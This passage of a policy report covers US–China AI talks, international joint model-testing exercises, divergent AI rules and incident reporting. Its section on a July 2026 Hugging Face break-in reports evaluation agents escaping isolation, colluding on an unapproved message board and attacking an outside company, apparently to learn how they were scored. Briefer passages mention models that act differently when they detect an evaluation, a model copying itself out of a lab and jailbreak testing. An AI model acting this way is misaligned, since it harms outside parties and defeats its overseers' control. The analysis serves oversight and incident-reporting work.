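Xiao describes a summer of retaliation between the United States and China. After Moonshot AI released Kimi K3, Americans argued over whether Chinese developers had copied abilities from American models by training on their output. Bessent raised the possibility of sanctions on Chinese AI companies, and China's Commerce Ministry accused Washington of double standards. A Chinese government database listed an alleged backdoor in Anthropic's Claude, and Alibaba banned its staff from using the model.

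Xiao criticises Washington for wanting to discuss shared risks while treating Chinese AI as a strategic threat, and Beijing for seeking serious technical talks without publishing an agenda. Xiao recommends that the two countries avoid new sanctions or technology restrictions immediately before a dialogue.

On 16 November, three days before Trump and Xi were due to meet in Shenzhen, the US Commerce Department tightened restrictions on China's access to advanced AI chips. The measures also covered chips in overseas data centres, where Chinese companies can rent computing power without importing hardware. Bessent said that Nvidia's H200 was still the most advanced chip China could buy under licence, and that Chinese customers had ordered few because the country was trying to build its own (AsiaOne, *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says*, 2026).

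### Shenzhen, November 2026

The meeting went ahead on 19 November. Trump told NBC that he and Xi had agreed it would be good to have "minimum guardrails" but had not discussed what those would be, according to BigGo Finance's *US, China Leaders Agree on "Minimum Guardrails" for AI at Third Summit* (2026).

China's official account is closer to Xi's earlier speeches. Xinhua's *Xi Jinping rencontre Donald Trump, appelant aux efforts continus* (2026) reports that Xi said the countries should communicate and coordinate more to guard against AI's security risks and keep AI under human control. Its summary of his remarks on AI does not mention guardrails or military decisions.

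Bessent made the military agreement public the next day on CNBC. He said the leaders had agreed that humans should "always be involved in any military decisions" that AI makes, and that AI should not act autonomously in "major military actions". A drone that chose and attacked a single truck without asking anyone would break the first promise but perhaps not the second. "Involved" could mean that an officer approves each strike or only that someone switched the system on. Udinmwen (2026), in *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, notes that neither side has explained how the agreement would work.

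If China confirmed Bessent's account, the agreement would go well beyond the Lima statement, because armed forces have much more use for AI in ordinary operations than in nuclear launches. For now, the public evidence for the agreement is mainly an American official's description.

It is also unclear whether the November round of the dialogue took place. The two presidents discussed AI that month, as both governments had promised, but the reports from Shenzhen describe a conversation between them, not a working session of specialists.

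### Who could carry out a promise?

Bessent is an unusual person to announce limits on weapons, since the Treasury commands no armed forces. He leads on AI because the dialogue grew out of the trade negotiations. Asia Society expects the small Treasury staff to struggle to coordinate all the agencies with a stake in AI. Bessent's Chinese counterpart, He Lifeng, oversees finance and trade. China's military follows AI through its own bodies, which neither the Commerce Ministry nor the Foreign Ministry can direct.

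Asia Society calls the underlying problem an "expertise-authority gap". In both countries, the people who know how to test frontier models have little power, and the agencies with power often cannot test the models. Xiao uses the same phrase, so this is not just an American complaint about China.

In the United States, most of the government's testing expertise is at the Center for AI Standards and Innovation (CAISI), which relies on voluntary agreements with developers and cannot stop a release. In April 2026, the White House removed CAISI's new director after four days because of an earlier job at Anthropic. In June, officials reportedly told CAISI to pause publication of its evaluations. An executive order that month encouraged but did not require developers to give the government up to 30 days of access to a powerful model before release.

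China has no direct equivalent of CAISI. The China AI Safety and Development Association is a network of universities, laboratories and think tanks. Some of its members test models, but the network itself does not. An American official who wanted to compare test results would not know which Chinese agency could speak for the government.

These gaps matter for the incident channel because an official can pass on a warning only if the developer has told the government and someone there understands what happened. Xiao therefore suggests starting with emergency contact points in the relevant agencies. That seems a better first step than a line between two trade negotiators, who would have to find an expert before explaining the problem.

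Misuse of AI for nuclear, biological and chemical weapons may be the easiest subject for technical talks, according to Asia Society. Neither government wants AI to help terrorists get such weapons. The US Energy Department has tested Anthropic's models for nuclear risks since 2024. Cyberattacks are harder to discuss because each government suspects the other of carrying them out. Asia Society expects even modest arrangements to take at least a year or two.

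### Can safety be separated from rivalry?

Optimists can point out that Xi still met Trump three days after the chip restrictions of 16 November, and still called for more cooperation on AI risk. This suggests that the governments can argue about chips and still discuss safety. Bessent said the military agreement had "nothing to do with competition". MacCarthy and Schonander report that Chris McGuire, a former Biden administration official who wants tighter export controls, also thinks such controls would not rule out cooperation on safety.

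But Xi had other reasons to attend. China was hosting the APEC summit, and the two governments were negotiating tariff cuts on about $30 billion of goods from each side. Their trade truce was also due to expire in January (Ng, 2026, *Trump, Xi signal closeness in Shenzhen even as trade, tech disputes linger*). Cancelling the meeting over chips would have put all of that at risk, so Xi's attendance is weak evidence that the AI talks could survive a dispute on their own.

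The subjects are not very separate in practice either. The same officials have handled tariffs and AI, and looser chip controls were among Xi's main requests in September. If the trade talks collapsed, the AI dialogue could easily end with them. MacCarthy and Schonander propose keeping export controls out of the AI talks and having specialists regularly exchange testing methods, with neither side asking for concessions.

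Sceptics answer that the talks have continued because they demand so little. No promise so far requires either country to delay a model, admit an inspector or report a particular kind of accident. The Lima pledge ruled out something neither side is known to have wanted, and the September agreement created a channel that nobody is obliged to use. Such undemanding promises do little to build the trust that an assurance game requires.

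Sheehan would reply that modest talks are still better than none. He hopes for something "short of cooperation" but better than "unbridled competition", and suggests that specialists compare ways to test models that behave differently when they detect an evaluation. Developers in both countries could use that knowledge without giving anything up. James Lewis of the Center for European Policy Analysis, who has negotiated with China, also thinks arms control is the wrong model for now, because the two sides see the risks differently and lack the data for such negotiations.

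The sceptics' reading fits the record better, though the opening section's three tests give mixed results. On the first test, the two governments use some of the same language. Both have endorsed human control of nuclear weapons and want to keep dangerous AI from criminals and terrorists. They differ more on loss of control. Xi mentions it often, and the Communist Party journal Qiushi has linked it to human survival, while Trump has endorsed guardrails without saying what they should prevent.

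On the second test, the governments have made a few real but small commitments: to keep humans in charge of nuclear decisions, to hold another exchange by November and to set up a channel. The phrase "minimum guardrails" does not count as a commitment because it specifies no action.

The third test is whether commitments hold when a sovereignty dispute makes them hard to keep. The chip restrictions created a sovereignty dispute, but the promise to keep talking was easy to keep. A harder case would be a Chinese developer losing control of a model days after new American sanctions. Beijing would then have to decide whether to warn Washington, which might use the news to justify more sanctions.

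## Safety testing and incident reporting across borders

The United States and China have not yet agreed on what counts as an AI incident. Since 2024, government testers in other forums have worked on the less contentious problem of how to measure what a model can do, while their governments' laws on AI have diverged.

### The network and its missing member

Ten members launched the International Network of AI Safety Institutes in November 2024: Australia, Canada, the EU, France, Japan, Kenya, Singapore, South Korea, the United Kingdom and the United States. They sought "technical alignment on AI safety research, testing, and guidance", according to the network's *Mission statement*. In December 2025, the UK government announced the network's present name, the International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation and Science (NAAIMES), in *Efforts to share best practices on AI measurement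 and evaluations driven forward*.

The Trump administration rejects global governance of AI but has kept its seat in the international network for AI measurement and evaluation. *International Network for Advanced AI Measurement, Evaluation, and Science Publishes Consensus Areas* (2026), published by the US standards agency NIST, says that NIST's CAISI takes part to promote practices that "reflect American values, and counter authoritarian influence", and will continue to advocate for US interests. Washington can easily accept a network that has no power over anyone, but these aims would make admitting China awkward.

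China was absent when the network began. Days before the Paris summit of February 2025, it put forward the China AI Safety and Development Association (CnAISDA), which DigiChina's *What do we know about China’s new AI safety institute?* (2025) interpreted as a bid for a seat. The Carnegie Endowment (2025) noted that China describes the association as its counterpart to the foreign institutes. China was still not a member when the network met in Seoul in July 2026.

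That same month, CnAISDA held a closed workshop in Shanghai for more than 70 people, including conference delegates from the United States, Britain, Singapore and South Korea. Tsinghua University's Institute for AI International Governance reports in *Closed-Door Evening Dialogue on “Frontier AI Safety and Critical Infrastructure”* (2026) that they discussed testing methods and mutual recognition of standards. Andrew Yao, a Turing Award-winning computer scientist at Tsinghua, named loss of control during long tasks as one of three main risks and called for reproducible evaluations. Specialists from both sides can evidently discuss the same methods, even though their institutes do not test models together.

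More than 30 countries and international organisations, including Britain, China and the EU, backed the 2026 edition of the International AI Safety Report, mostly by nominating experts to advise its writers. *Time* magazine reported that the United States, which had backed the 2025 edition, declined to back this one. The report therefore has the backing of China, which is outside the testing network, but not of the United States, which belongs to it. The report has had some influence in China, where its categories of misuse, malfunction and systemic risk appear in AI law, according to participants in the forum that Tanner and colleagues summarise.

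### What the joint tests found

The network has run three joint exercises, mainly to compare methods. The results are therefore more useful for understanding testing than for judging how dangerous any model is.

| Exercise | Who ran the tests | Models | Subject |
|---|---|---|---|
| Pilot, late 2024 | United States, Britain, Singapore | Llama 3.1 405B | School mathematics, reading and knowledge in 14 languages |
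| Languages, 2025 | Mainly Singapore | Mistral Large and Gemma 2 | Safeguards in ten languages |
| Agents, 2025 | Singapore for fraud and data leaks; Britain, the EU and Australia for cyber security | Four unnamed models | Fraud and leaks in nine languages, and hacking exercises |

In the pilot, three institutes tested the same model on the same questions and got different scores, as Singapore AISI's *A Pilot Testing Exercise from the International Network of AI Safety Institutes* (2024) describes:

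| Test | Singapore | Britain | United States |
|---|---|---|---|
| School mathematics, % correct | 89.9, later 96.2 | 94.8 | 96.4 |
| Reading, score out of 100 | 77.5 | 73.3 | 82.7 |

The gap in mathematics arose because the institutes had set different limits on the length of the model's reasoning and used different software to pick out its final answer. Once they compared code and removed these differences, the gap nearly disappeared.

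The gap in reading arose because the American testers chose to tell the model to reason step by step and spent time improving their instructions, while the others gave it basic ones. If a law had placed extra duties on any model scoring above 80, the American result would have triggered them and the other two would not have. For a dangerous ability, the higher figure is probably the better guide, since a determined attacker would also work to get the most out of a model.

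The language exercise used more than 6,000 newly translated prompts to test whether models would help with crimes, privacy violations or intellectual property breaches, and whether users could trick them into ignoring their safeguards. *Improving Methodologies for LLM Evaluations Across Global Languages* (Vij, Chua and colleagues, 2026) reports that safeguards were usually slightly weaker outside English, and weakest against such tricks. In Cantonese, Malay, Mandarin, Telugu and Kiswahili, models sometimes gave a warning and then some of the harmful instructions. An English-only test would have missed this, so countries have a practical reason to pool their testers.

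But the members did not have equal roles. Singapore ran the tests in all ten languages, while Kenya graded the Kiswahili answers and wrote the analysis of them. *Who Can Evaluate AI Independently?* (2026), a study of African evaluation projects, describes the exercise as "extractive collaboration" because Kenya did not choose the models, define the measures or repeat the evaluation. The next exercise was a modest improvement, because Kenya contributed ten fraud tasks of its own.

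That exercise tested agents, which can use tools as well as answer questions. *International Joint Testing Exercise* (Seah, Zheng and colleagues, 2026) reports average pass rates of about 46% for one model and 23% for the other on fraud and data leaks. These rates don't measure safety alone, because an agent could also fail by refusing a harmless request or using its tools badly. A model could also appear safe because it lacked skill. Canadian testers found that the models often could not operate tools in Farsi, which sometimes stopped them from completing a harmful task. The testers expect the models to become less safe in Farsi as their skills improve.

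Two other models graded the agents' work. Depending on the language, human graders disagreed with one model in 15% to 36% of cases and with the other in 23% to 41%. The models were usually more lenient than the humans. Governments that want to compare results would therefore need to agree on the grader as well as the questions.

In the hacking exercises, rewording the instructions or removing a single tool made no significant difference. Flaws in the tests were a bigger problem. A keyword search found signs of technical faults in 40% of one model's failed attempts and 13% of the other's. Four of ten attempts at one task failed because it named a file that did not exist. A regulator relying on such scores could easily underestimate what a model can do. The published report also contradicts itself about which of the two models did worse when testers made the output more random.

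No American body is listed among the participants in the two later exercises, but the hacking tests used software that CAISI had written, so American methods remained part of the work.

### Agreement on methods

The members published their first joint guide, *Automated Evaluation of Large Language Models* (NAAIMES, 2026), in July 2026. It explains to outside evaluators how to choose a test, draw out a model's full abilities, record the settings and look for faults. It builds on an American draft standard and notes that the EU's code of practice requires evaluations to be valid and reproducible. American and European officials can evidently agree on how to run a test while their governments disagree about what the law should require.

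This is more impressive because the network met in Seoul and completed its guide the month after Washington cut off Anthropic's foreign users, including those in the territories of the network's nine other members. Sanctions made it risky for cyber incident teams to contact each other in 2022, but no law has yet created that risk for the institutes.

However, the guide omits the hardest subjects: interpreting results, trying to defeat a model's safeguards, testing how a model tends to behave, and studying how much it helps people carry out a task. It also leaves most of the special problems of testing agents to other publications. A rule on catastrophic risk would need nearly all of these. For example, a regulator worried about biological weapons would want to know whether a model helps a novice do more than an internet search would, and multiple-choice questions cannot show that.

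The members plan to work on agents next, according to UK AISI's *International evaluation best practice and open questions in AI measurement* (2026). That work will be a better test of whether agreement on methods can last, because its results would be more directly relevant to whether a government should let a company release a product.

### Three sets of rules

The EU, the United States and China now treat the same kind of model very differently:

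| | European Union | United States (federal) | China |
|---|---|---|---|
| Main duties | Assess and reduce systemic risks, protect the model from theft and report serious incidents | None under Executive Order 14409 | Pass a security assessment and register many public services; label AI-made content |
| Government access | The Commission can demand access to evaluate a model | Up to 30 days before release, if the developer agrees | Regulators can examine services before public launch |
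| Enforcement | Fines of up to 3% of worldwide turnover or €15 million, whichever is higher, and limits on sale | None under the order | Orders to correct or suspend a service |

The EU's duties for general-purpose models have applied since August 2025, but the Commission could not enforce them until 2 August 2026. Tanner and colleagues note that the EU has postponed its separate duties on "high-risk" uses of AI by 16 months. The EU therefore gave way to pressure for lighter regulation of uses such as hiring software but kept its rules for the most capable models on schedule.

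In the United States, President Trump signed Executive Order 14409 on 2 June, which sets up a classified process for deciding which models count as "covered frontier models" and rules out mandatory licensing. According to Tanner and colleagues, the order does not directly mention testing, and gives no purpose for the 30 days of access beyond identifying covered models. It puts the Treasury, the National Security Agency and the federal cyber security agency in charge, and gives NIST only a consultative role. CAISI, which is part of NIST, has separate testing agreements with OpenAI, Anthropic, Google DeepMind, Microsoft and xAI, but it is unclear whether these will connect to the order. CAISI agrees methods with foreign institutes, but may therefore not be the first American body to get access to a new model.

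China has compulsory checks, but they are mostly about content. *Advancing a Global Framework for AI Safety and Governance* (Zeng and Ó hÉigeartaigh, 2025) lists China's 2023 rules for generative AI services, its labelling rules and its AI Safety Governance Framework. The framework covers loss of control but is non-binding guidance. Under a national standard for generative AI services, developers should prepare at least 2,000 test questions and get acceptable answers to at least 90% of a sample. Many of the questions concern political and social content. A European evaluator could use the same procedure to test whether a model helps with weapons, but would need different questions and would probably not accept a 10% failure rate.

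China also wants a role in setting the methods. At the ITU's AI summit in Geneva in July, a Chinese state research academy that is a founding member of CnAISDA launched an initiative inviting organisations worldwide to pool their tests and evaluation resources. If the initiative attracts countries outside the network, the world could end up with two collections of tests, though evaluators could use both.

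### The Hugging Face break-in

In July 2026, OpenAI agents in a cybersecurity evaluation broke into Hugging Face, a company that hosts AI models and data. METR later found that about 1,200 agents, which were supposed to be isolated, had communicated on an unapproved message board, and that about 700 had joined the attack. They seemed mainly to be trying to learn how the evaluation was scored.

It is surprisingly hard to say whom the companies had to tell:

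| Rule | Who reports to whom | Deadline | Did it apply? |
|---|---|---|---|
| California's SB 53 | Developer to the state's emergency services office | 15 days, with faster warning if lives are in danger | Doubtful |
| EU code of practice | Developer to the EU's AI Office | Five days for a serious cyber security breach | Disputable if the models were unreleased |
| EU data protection law | Hugging Face to a data protection authority | 72 hours | Only if the breach put Europeans' personal data at risk |
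| Executive Order 14409 | Nobody | None | No |

California's law covers four kinds of incident. Three involve death, injury or the harm from an actual catastrophe, and the break-in is not reported to have caused any of these. The fourth is a model deceiving its developer to escape control, in a way that shows a materially greater risk of catastrophe, unless this happens in a test designed to provoke such deception. Lawyers could dispute whether a hacking evaluation that went wrong fits that description. So one of the clearest cases yet of agents escaping their limits may have fallen outside the American law written with such events in mind. None of the rules in the table requires a developer to warn a company attacked by its agents.

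Those who examined the break-in had very different powers. METR, a private non-profit, cannot demand records, so it depended on what OpenAI agreed to show it. The Los Angeles Times reported that California sued OpenAI on 16 November, alleging that the attack was a foreseeable result of inadequate safeguards. A lawsuit is slower than an inspection, but a court can order a company to hand over documents. By mid-October, the European Commission had reportedly asked OpenAI and Anthropic how they contained and tested their models. On 4 December Reuters, citing Bloomberg, reported that the Commission planned to open formal investigations of both companies as soon as that month.

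Anthropic was included because it had disclosed three incidents of its own on 30 July. Qiao and colleagues say the OpenAI model got around its controls, whereas Anthropic's test environments were set up wrongly and let models reach outside systems. Better configuration might prevent accidents like Anthropic's but not those like OpenAI's.

### What a common form could settle

Even well-informed people described the break-in differently. Tanner and colleagues' summary of a forum on 23 July attributes it to "OpenAI researchers testing prerelease models", which could suggest that people carried it out. A common report could have covered whether anyone had instructed the agents to attack an outside company, whether the developer had released the model, how the isolation failed, which systems the agents reached and whether the developer had regained control. If OpenAI and Anthropic had both filed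 one, regulators could have seen sooner that two leading developers had a similar problem.

The OECD published a common framework for reporting AI incidents in February 2025, so governments have a starting point. But Qiao and colleagues found that fewer than 30% of the 24 countries they assessed had relatively stable arrangements for reporting incidents and sharing near misses. The OECD's monitor recorded more than 4,600 AI incidents and hazards in the media from January to August 2026, about as many as in all of 2025. Press reports are a poor substitute for such arrangements, though, because journalists seldom learn of an accident that stays inside a laboratory.

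Governments will also find it harder to agree on categories for AI incidents than for nuclear accidents. Mengesha gives the example of a model that copies itself out of a laboratory but fails to improve itself. Governments could reasonably disagree about whether that was an emergency. They might do better to report the facts first and rate the severity later.

The dispute about authority would have remained even with a better form. The EU's AI Act exempts research and testing before a model goes on the market, and some lawyers argue that this puts the companies' evaluations outside the Commission's authority. The exemption does not cover "testing in real world conditions", and the agents did reach a real company. But the Act defines such testing as a planned trial of a system for its intended purpose, and an accident hardly fits that definition. OpenAI could also point out that the break-in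 happened before the Commission's enforcement powers began, though the Commission could reply that the duties had already been in force for a year.

The Commission has the stronger argument on safety, because a rule that applies only from release would miss accidents like this one. The companies have a reasonable argument about sovereignty, since they could face a European investigation over tests in American laboratories. California's suit raises less of a sovereignty problem, because OpenAI has its headquarters there. Even if the facts were identical in all these proceedings, the governments could still disagree about who may act on them.

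### Accepting one another's tests

"Mutual recognition" can mean accepting another country's decision that a model is safe, or only accepting its test results. The second is much more realistic and has a good precedent in chemicals. Under an OECD system that dates from 1981, member countries accept one another's safety data if the laboratory followed agreed methods and passed inspections. A German regulator cannot reject a Japanese toxicity test just because it took place in Japan, but can still ban a chemical that Japan allows.

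AI testers could start the same way, by exchanging the questions, settings, answers and scores from a test so that each government could apply its own legal threshold. The pilot's mathematics scores show why the settings have to be included. UK AISI reports that Canada's institute argues for as much openness as possible but would withhold dangerous material, such as questions about biological weapons. However, a foreign regulator would most need to check that material. Close allies might share it in confidence, but the United States and China seem very unlikely to.

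AI is also harder to test than a chemical, partly because a developer may update a model within weeks. An accepted result would therefore need an expiry date. The result also depends on how hard the testers try. If one institute shows that a model can find a serious software flaw, another can repeat the test and confirm it. But if an institute finds no dangerous capability, the model may be harmless or the testers may have missed something. Governments could therefore accept one another's evidence of danger fairly readily, but should be slower to accept evidence of safety.

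The network's members seem able to accept one another's automated test results, because they already agree on much of the method. Chinese and Western institutes could begin with open-weight models. The British and American institutes tested China's Kimi K3 in July, and CnAISDA's members could run the same tests and compare scores without anyone revealing a trade secret. But neither side would learn from this about the models that developers keep inside their laboratories, where an accident like July's is more likely to begin.
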